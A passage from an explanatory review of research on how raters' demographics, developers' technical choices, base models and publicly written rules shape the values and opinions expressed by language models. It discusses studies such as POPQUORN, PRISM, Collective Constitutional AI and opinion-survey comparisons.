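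In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the balanced answers and spread widely in every direction. Plenty of Americans preferred traditional answers and plenty of Indians preferred secular ones, so nationality alone is a poor predictor of what a given person will choose. But some of the spread must be chance, because each person made only about seven choices on each dimension, and someone who picked at random would often have seemed to lean one way.

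The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the region the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards tradition and security. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results don't show whether raters, pretraining text or developers' rules caused the lean.

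### Real gaps and poor predictions

If background affects ratings, knowing a person's background should help predict that person's ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five datasets, including DICES and both POPQUORN tasks described above. The five datasets contained 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict the rating a particular person would give a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the person, or both.

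Demographic details improved predictions for new texts when the raters had appeared in the training data. The raters' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the numbers gave no further benefit. Demographics barely helped with raters who were not in the training data.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the demographic details had helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater's combination of characteristics was unique in the dataset. If only one rater is a Black woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The model had learned the habits of individual raters and very little about the groups they belonged to.

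This finding is compatible with Pei and Jurgens, whose data supplied two of the five tasks, although the two seem to contradict each other. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a comment's offensiveness from 1 to 5. One group averages 3.0 and the other 3.4, a larger gap than any in the POPQUORN table. The standard deviation within each group, a measure of how far ratings typically are from the group's average, is 1.2.

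With 500 people in each group, the gap is more than five times its margin of sampling error. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries, so a researcher would rightly report a highly significant difference. Each group's average is only 0.2 from the overall average of 3.2, however, so the share of the variance that group membership explains is

0.2² / (0.2² + 1.2²) = 0.04 / 1.48 ≈ 2.7%

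Guessing each person's rating from their group's average gives a typical error only 1.4% smaller than guessing 3.2 for everyone. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random person from the higher-scoring group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

In earlier work cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, Hu and Collier found that raters' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in ratings in every real dataset they examined. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that their own result may reflect how small these effects are, rather than language models being unable to learn them. The DICES task also had only 104 raters, so the model had few people in any group to learn from.

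A small share of variance can still matter to a developer, who usually works with average ratings rather than individual ones. Suppose a filter removes every comment with an average offensiveness above 3.2. The comment in the example would stay if all the raters came from the lower-scoring group, but would be removed if they all came from the other group. The mix of groups can therefore decide a close case, even though group membership is a poor predictor of any one rater's opinion.

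Using a model to stand in for a missing group of raters is risky. Mehrotra and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rate POPQUORN texts, with and without instructions to answer as a person of a given background. Among the age groups compared, its errors were largest for people aged 50 and over. A developer who used AI feedback to replace missing older raters could therefore get their views wrong.

### Whether there is a view to record

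A group's ratings are useful evidence of its values only if its members have a view on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people answered almost at random when researchers asked them the same political question again months later.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and made one up on the spot in 14. This may be a little harsh, because PRISM's participants scored several answers side by side on a slider that showed no numbers, so the same greeting could reasonably score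 higher next to worse answers.

The results from their other dataset, PluriHarms, are harder to dismiss. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

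When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient rather than cancelling out. Another possibility is that the filter partly removed lenient people, whose view might be sincere, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

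They also found that demographics, ideology and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so balancing the groups wouldn't remove it. This helps to explain why background predicts individual ratings so poorly, since it can't predict momentary changes in how a person rates. If half of the variance within each group in the example above were momentary noise, group membership would explain about 5% of the remaining variance, which is nearly twice as much as before but still small.

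Collecting more ratings averages out random errors, but not errors that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could cause shared errors, because a whole team working under the same strain might start to reward the same kinds of answer. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data for it yet. It seems worth testing, given the time pressure that American data workers have described. Such an effect would also complicate comparisons between countries, since raters in Nairobi and New York may differ in their working conditions as well as their cultures.

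### From a rating to a trained model

None of these rating gaps shows that a model trained on the ratings would behave differently, and some would probably disappear in training. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and a group that scores every comment 0.3 points higher still ranks the comments in the same order. Its higher scores would not change what a reward model learns from those comparisons, although they would change the results of a filter with a fixed cutoff. The gaps in the POPQUORN table are overall averages of this kind. A disagreement about particular content, like the one over the lynching conversation, is more likely to reverse a comparison and so affect the model.

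Raters also can't express a preference for an answer that nobody shows them. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, all four usually lacked traditional values, or lacked any emphasis on security. They then tried to tune two Llama models towards each set of values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred answers in place of human raters. When the answers were sampled in the usual way, training barely changed the models, and their answers beat the original models' only about half the time. The tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time when the researchers had instead asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values. A company could therefore hire a representative team of raters and learn almost nothing from its diversity if the answers they compare are too alike.

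Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare raters on identical choices.

Training can also enlarge a gap, as in the tobacco example. To find out whether training reduces or enlarges a given difference between raters, researchers have to train models on different groups' ratings.

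## Experiments that change the raters, the programmers or the rules

The cleanest way to test someone's influence on a model is to change that person's contribution and keep everything else the same. Researchers have tried this with raters, programmers, base models and written rules. Raters' backgrounds seem to affect the finished model, but developers' technical choices can matter as much or more, including some that seem unrelated to values.

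### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned the same models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each person rated five chatbot answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

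Every prompt concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. One prompt was "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" The researchers generated the answers with a small "uncensored" model, which they chose because it had no safety filter. They sometimes told it to reply as an empathetic person, or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the raters saw a wide range of replies.

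The groups rated these answers differently. Ali and colleagues report that men found them 18% less toxic than women did, Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the differences in probability are smaller. If a White participant had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware, an otherwise similar Black participant would have had a 59% chance. If a liberal had a 50% chance, an otherwise similar conservative would have had a 56% chance. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five questions.

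The researchers then tuned seven small open models with DPO. They trained one copy of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on men's, using equal numbers of ratings. They did the same with the emotional awareness ratings of liberals and conservatives, and of White and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the toxicity of the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and classified each answer as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

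Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. The gap between models tuned on White and Black raters' ratings was similar, at 0.046. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Each gap appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For example, the models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

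Tuning on everyone's ratings raised the emotional awareness score by only 0.083 over the untuned models, and the gap between the models tuned on liberal and conservative raters was more than half that size. For toxicity, tuning on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242, and the gap between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that. The comparison is rough because the group models learned from far fewer ratings. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, compared with 5,475 from the full sample.

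### What the emotional awareness score measures

Oddly, Black and conservative participants gave the original answers higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower.

One possible explanation is that generous raters give a model less to learn from. Suppose a strict group scores two answers 2 and 4, and a generous group scores both 4. Only the strict group's ratings show the model which answer to prefer. If this explains the gap, the two groups might largely agree about which answers are best and differ mainly in how they use the scale.

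Another possibility is that the groups value different kinds of reply and that GPT-4o-mini gives high scores to only one kind. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't ask the groups to rate the tuned models. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether Black users would prefer a model tuned on Black raters' judgements, which is probably what supporters of representative rating would most like to know. Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores from liberal and White feedback as improvements, but they are improvements only by GPT-4o-mini's standard. Two human experts checked 50 answers, and their judgements matched GPT-4o-mini's about 85% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini judges obvious cases reasonably well, but two experts can't represent the groups whose standards are in question.

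It is also unclear how much the results depend on the particular people in each group. Using seven models guards against results peculiar to one model, but all seven learned from the same participants, so if a few Black or conservative raters had unusual tastes, every model could have picked them up. Dividing the raters at random, tuning a model on each half and comparing the two models would help test this, but the paper reports no such check. In PRISM, random groups of participants produced quite different rankings of chatbots, so models tuned on random halves might also differ noticeably. Agreement within the groups in this study was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

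The exact numbers probably won't apply to a commercial chatbot. These models were small and uncensored, so they had more room than usual to become less toxic, and prompts about gender may divide men and women more than prompts about travel or tax. But the experiment provides better evidence than a rating study can that differences between groups of raters survive training.

### Combining ratings that disagree

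Participants disagreed on an answer's score about 85% of the time, so the researchers tried five methods of handling disagreement in the toxicity ratings and tuned the seven models on each resulting version of the ratings. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untuned models. The number of unanimous labels is an estimate from the overall rate of disagreement.

| Method | Labels to learn from | Reduction in toxicity |
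|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information, which seems right. They also conclude that suppressing minority views weakens a model's safety, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

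Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every score, even though it also reduces the raters' differing scores to a single number. It had no more labels than majority voting, so the quantity of data can't explain why it did better either. More likely, majority voting did badly because each answer had about three raters choosing among five scores, so often no score had a majority and the researchers broke the tie at random. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than using one rater's score. The poor result for unanimous answers is probably largely due to how few of them there were.

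It still makes sense for developers to use all the ratings they paid for, and to keep the full rating scale. Tuning on the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for yes or no, although the yes-or-no version also left out every neutral rating. Developers who reduce a graded preference to a win or a loss may be discarding information in the same way.

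### Programmers and their data

Public arguments about biased AI often blame the programmers, who are mostly men and come from a few ethnic groups. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this with a randomised trial of about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were taking an intensive course at a large research university, and the others were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program, though not a language model, to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Each then applied the program to 20,000 new people, and the researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with real test scores.

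The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The first received flawed training data, in which some kinds of people were missing in a realistic way. An employer has this problem when it knows the performance only of the people it hired.
- The second received data without this flaw.
- The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw.

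The researchers also varied how much the engineers stood to gain from good predictions. To test for discrimination, they included pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for gender.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of better data came from changes in how the engineers worked. Those with good data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives, presumably because extra effort achieved more. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but had little effect on bias. The guide helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

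Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. The same was true of engineers who showed less implicit bias about gender and careers on a psychological test. The result is more informative about gender than about race, because about 29% of the engineers (well over a hundred) were women but only about 5% (roughly 20) were Black or Latino. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in a group that small.

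Demographics did matter in another way. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, while a man's and a woman's mistakes were less alike. This makes mixed teams useful even if no member is less biased than the others. If two programs have errors of the same typical size, the squared error of their average is

squared error of the average = squared error of one program × (1 + r) / 2

where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes 10% of the squared error, and with a correlation of 0.5 it removes 25%. These correlations are only for illustration, but the trial found the same kind of benefit when the researchers averaged predictions across groups.

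Unlike Cowgill's engineers, whose predictions were judged against maths test results, chatbot developers decide for themselves what counts as a good answer, and on the tobacco question no test can correct them. The trial is therefore decent evidence that hiring different programmers won't repair bad data, but it provides little evidence about whether different people would write different rules. Its argument for mixed teams may also be harder to apply to chatbots, since a company doesn't average its employees' views of good behaviour. Employees negotiate a single document, and the most senior person's view may prevail.

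### The base model

Developers usually build a reward model by adjusting an existing language model with raters' comparisons. Christian and colleagues examined how much of the original model's outlook remains afterward. They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, with 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

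The researchers had each reward model score possible answers from a word list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

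This was a medium-sized effect, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. The difference was one of emphasis, since even the Llama group's ten highest-scoring words included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words. In one case, the same developer had trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model's top answer was a form of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model's was a form of "Love".

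Raters can't have caused this difference, because Christian and colleagues also found it in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any preference tuning. The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size.

The researchers then trained their own reward models to see whether more ratings would remove the gap. They gave models built on Llama and Gemma identical data and settings, and varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Only runs with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more largely overcame it. The choice between two preference datasets had little effect.

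Even that may be optimistic, because the gap between Llama and Gemma was still striking in reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities, so it may also have preserved the model's values. Reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their gap with Llama had not closed at the largest amount of data tested.

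By comparison, Ali's team had only 5,475 ratings of each quality, and a project that collects ratings from a small community might have fewer. So little data will probably leave much of the base model's outlook unchanged, whoever the raters are. Community Alignment, with its 233,319 comparisons, is one of the few public collections of diverse preferences large enough to have a good chance of changing that outlook.

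The tests used mostly one-word answers, so it's hard to say how a mild preference for "freedom" would affect a page of advice about a family dispute. They also can't show which people were responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, filters and design, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. But a developer who picks a base model for its speed or price also picks some of its values, probably without meaning to.

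Preference tuning can add differences of its own. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Ryan, Held and Yang compared how models handled English dialects, other languages, and opinions from and about different countries before and after tuning. Tuning created disparities between English dialects and between countries' opinions, but it also improved the models' abilities in several languages. The models are now old. This kind of comparison also doesn't isolate the raters' influence, because it measures the whole tuning process, including the sample answers and the choice of prompts.

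### Rules written by the public

Rules are easier to change than a workforce or pretraining data. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write some rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on those rules and report the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

The 1,002 participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance them by race. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a rule could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

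The next step largely determined what kind of rules would come out. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers gave each statement a score for consensus:

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which left 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. If support was equal in both groups, a statement needed about 85% in each to pass. A statement with unanimous support in one group still failed if fewer than 72% of the other group agreed.

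This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also filters out almost everything people argue about. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B wanted a chatbot to raise the ethics of selling tobacco. The score would be 0.54, so the public's list would contain no rule on the subject. The chatbot's behavior would then depend on its pretraining, its earlier tuning and any more general rules that had passed. A public process can therefore be fair to everyone who took part and still leave the hardest questions to other people's choices.

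About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its rules also described good behaviour to encourage more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining text, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seeds (the starting numbers that control chance in training). Their experiment is one of the best controlled on the subject. The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and maths, and raters who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The models differed by 22 points on a scale of harmlessness, so raters would choose one over the other about 53% of the time. The paper calls this score harmfulness in one place and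 harmlessness in another, so it's hard to be sure which model was less harmful.

The clearest difference was in a test of social bias, which asks questions about a text that doesn't give enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's rules was less biased in all nine categories. Its improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public list's emphasis on accessibility. However, the nine scores come from a single pair of models, so they aren't independent tests, and the researchers didn't repeat the training to see how much the scores vary by chance.

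Neither model leaned further left or right than the other. But the answers of the model trained on the public's rules were two to three percentage points less similar to Americans' answers in opinion polls than the other model's were, across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the wish for impartiality expressed by a representative group of Americans. Opinion polls are therefore a poor test of whether a model follows the public's wishes for it.

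The model did discuss some sensitive subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's rules refused to answer. The researchers wrote prompts like this one to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how often an ordinary user would notice a difference. Both models are also several generations old.

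### OpenAI's survey and what it changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI wrote three of the four answers to reflect a range of opinions, which keeps raters from having to compare nearly identical answers.

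A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of answers, chance agreement would be 50%. The agreement is high for such subjective questions, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the written rules. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

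OpenAI's researchers used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they would increase agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' rankings and explanations. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals captured what they meant.

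OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI says it weighed risks that participants could not see in single conversations, such as large-scale political manipulation, which is a reasonable concern. The company was also less likely to accept changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules.

The survey led OpenAI to change a document, but OpenAI reported no comparison between models trained on the old and new versions, so the survey's effect on what ChatGPT tells people is unknown. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about what people want, while the company kept its authority over the rules.

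### Which choices had the largest effects

These studies have no common scale, so it isn't possible to fully rank the effects of raters, programmers, base models and rules. But Ali's team compared several choices using the same two scores. One choice was between DPO and GRPO, a newer method in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. The table shows how much difference each choice made.

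| Choice | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 | not tested |
| Five-point or yes-or-no scale | 0.044 | not tested |
| Women or men as raters | 0.035 | not significant |
| Liberals or conservatives as raters | not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | not significant | 0.046 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than demographics. That is true for toxicity, where the training method made about four times as much difference as the raters' gender. For emotional awareness, the raters' politics and race mattered almost as much as the training method. Another team might get better results from GRPO with different settings, which would shrink the effect in the top row.

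The other studies rank only some of the influences. In Cowgill's trial, the quality of the data mattered more than who wrote the program. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, the base model mattered more than the choice of preference dataset until there were about 100,000 comparisons. Both results suggest that a developer's starting material is harder to overcome than people usually assume. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, new rules changed bias scores and the handling of some sensitive questions but left ability and perceived helpfulness almost unchanged. This is roughly what one would expect when half of the rules overlap and the rest are uncontroversial.

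Some raters work in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, but none of these experiments tuned a model on ratings from one of those countries and compared it with the same model tuned on American ratings. Researchers could now run a version of this experiment with Community Alignment, which includes thousands of comparisons by people in India and Brazil who judged the same answers as Americans.

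## Comparing models' answers with opinion surveys

Because outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot with different raters, many researchers have instead given language models questions from opinion surveys and looked for the groups of people whose answers are most similar. Recent models' answers still match those of educated, well-off and secular people in rich Western countries somewhat better than those of others. The differences are mostly small, and some depend on how researchers ask the questions and calculate the match.

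### The opinion alignment score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced the method that most later studies adapt. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions from American polls, with answers ranging, for example, from "A great deal" to "Not at all". A model assigns a probability to everything it could write next, so the researchers took its probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. The result is the model's distribution of answers, and the equivalent for a group of people is the share who chose each option. Some researchers instead ask the model to state the percentages (*Speak vs. Know*, 2026).

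The opinion alignment score measures how close the two spreads are. For a question with N answers in a natural order, it is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of answers needed to turn one distribution into the other. For example, moving 10% of the answers by two steps adds 0.2 to W. The distance is largest, at N − 1, when everyone in one group picks the first answer and everyone in the other picks the last. Researchers average the score over all questions. An average of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the two groups chose opposite ends of the scale on every question.

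Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A model with the reverse spread (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) has running totals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. W is the sum of the gaps between the two sets of totals, 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

A model that always gives the group's favourite answer also scores 0.67, because its running totals are all 1 and the gaps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the first model, which leans the wrong way, from this one, which leans the right way but lacks the group's variety.

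A model that chooses at random does better than either. The table also includes a second group, which favours the same answer but has more agreement among its members.

| Model's answers (%) | Divided group (40/30/20/10) | United group (70/20/10/0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed (10/20/30/40) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Always the first answer | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Random (25/25/25/25) | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The random model seems to represent the divided group, although it has no opinions at all.

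### Recent models and European opinion

In the most recent comparison, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 47 questions from the European Social Survey. They asked each question 20 times, took the model's most common answer and measured its distance from the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Like Santurkar's score, theirs runs from 0 to 1, but it compares the model with one person at a time, so the two scores aren't comparable.

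| Groups compared | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Sweden minus Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants minus Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their income minus least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Women minus men | 0.010 |

A difference of 0.09 means that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a typical Bulgarian's answer was about one step further from the models' answers than a typical Swede's. Scores also rose with education, with a noticeable jump for people with doctorates, and were lower among more religious people.

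A few topics may account for several of these gaps. Some questions concern gay rights and equality between men and women, and most of the models either refused to answer them or supported equal rights. People with traditional views on those subjects would then get lower scores, and such views are probably more common among religious people.

Other results don't fit the idea that models reflect the views of an urban, online elite. People on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than people in big cities did. Those who spent the least time online were among the best matched, along with those who spent the most. If the models had simply absorbed the opinions of people who write on the web, the group that spent the least time online should have matched badly.

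Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, which was about as much as 15 social characteristics combined. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give each country a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, the gaps between countries barely shrank. Having fewer rich graduates therefore doesn't fully explain Bulgaria's low score. But on 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most models, so some of the national gap may reflect current politics more than deep cultural differences.

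The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tended to choose the middle of the scale. The middle is never very far from anyone's answer, so a model that chooses it can score well without matching many people's answers.

### Comparisons across the world

Worldwide studies often use a cultural map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues used the same dimensions to vary their chatbot answers. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) used ten questions, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride, to place models on a version of this map covering 88 countries. They could place ten of their 12 models, and all ten, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the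 newest of the 12, and most of the others were small open models from 2024 or earlier.

The study repeats an influential 2024 study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao and colleagues, which placed five of OpenAI's GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The average position of Nguyen and Ahmad's models was only 0.39 map units from the one Tao's team reported. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries in the later GPT versions, but the Western default did not disappear.

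Two studies from 2023 had similar findings. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions that *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces to the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. They found gaps between countries that persisted even when they told a model which country to represent. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues found that models' answers to psychological questionnaires were unusual by world standards and most resembled those of people in WEIRD societies.

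Santy and colleagues compared models' judgements with volunteers' ratings instead of polls. By May 2023, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries had judged how acceptable various actions were or whether texts were hateful. On acceptability, GPT-4's judgements correlated at 0.74 with the average ratings of volunteers from English-speaking countries, and at 0.47 with those of volunteers from a group of African and Islamic countries.

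This gap is probably exaggerated, because English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings for each of the 300 actions and the African and Islamic group supplied only about one. An average of 28 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Based on how closely the English-speaking volunteers agreed with one another, a single rating per action from them would have correlated with GPT-4's at only about 0.54. Volunteers from "Confucian" countries, a category that covers much of East Asia, also reached 0.74, with fewer than two ratings per action. GPT-4's judgements on this task were therefore not distinctively Western, at least when compared with those of volunteers who visit an academic website.

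### Before and after human feedback

Santurkar and colleagues compared models with and without human feedback, which helps show when in training a lean appears. They used 1,498 questions from Pew, an American polling organisation, and calculated scores for 60 groups in the United States. The nine models they tested came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are now obsolete.

The models trained without human feedback best matched low-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models best matched people who were liberal, well-off, well-educated and not religious. The table compares davinci, one of OpenAI's base models, with text-davinci-003, a later tuned model.

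| American group | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model matched all these groups less well than the base model did. It became closer to liberals and the rich relative to the other groups only because its match with them fell by less.

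Much of the fall came from the tuned model's answers becoming less varied. On most questions, it gave a single answer more than 99% of the time. For example, its answers implied over 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is higher than any real group of Democrats would give. Santurkar and colleagues found that on contentious topics the model had moved towards the most common answers of liberals and moderates. It resembled the model in the worked example that always gives the group's most common answer.

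Human feedback didn't always have this effect. AI21's tuned model still answered much like the base models. Even OpenAI's tuned models weren't liberal on every topic, and two of them best matched conservatives on religion.

All nine models poorly represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Each of the 60 groups also answered more like the American public as a whole than any model did. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

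### Why reward models seem to match different people

Elle applied the same kind of score to seven open reward models, mostly in 2024, and got nearly the opposite profile. Reward models score answers rather than choose them, so Elle had each one score every possible answer to a poll question and converted the scores into a distribution over the answers. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme politics ranked low. The rankings were broadly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adding a description of a group to the prompt had almost no useful effect.

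This is puzzling because reward models guide the tuning that was supposed to have made chat models' answers resemble those of liberal, educated people. One explanation is that Elle tested open reward models rather than the private ones OpenAI used, so the raters, prompts and instructions behind them were different.

Another possible explanation is that the reward models kept many of their values from pretraining. Their profile looks fairly similar to that of Santurkar's base models, which also matched people with low incomes. Christian and colleagues also found that values from pretraining persist in reward models.

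The two profiles could even come from the same preferences, because tuning sharpens them. Suppose a reward model's scores convert to shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the four answers. These shares match the divided group in the earlier table perfectly and score 0.80 with the united group. Developers use the reward model to tune a base model that was equally likely to give each answer, multiplying the reward by 5 as in the tobacco example. This raises each share to the fifth power before rescaling, so the tuned model gives the first answer about 79% of the time and the second about 19%. It scores 0.75 with the divided group and 0.95 with the united one. Both models rank the answers in the same order, but the tuned model seems to represent the united group rather than the divided one.

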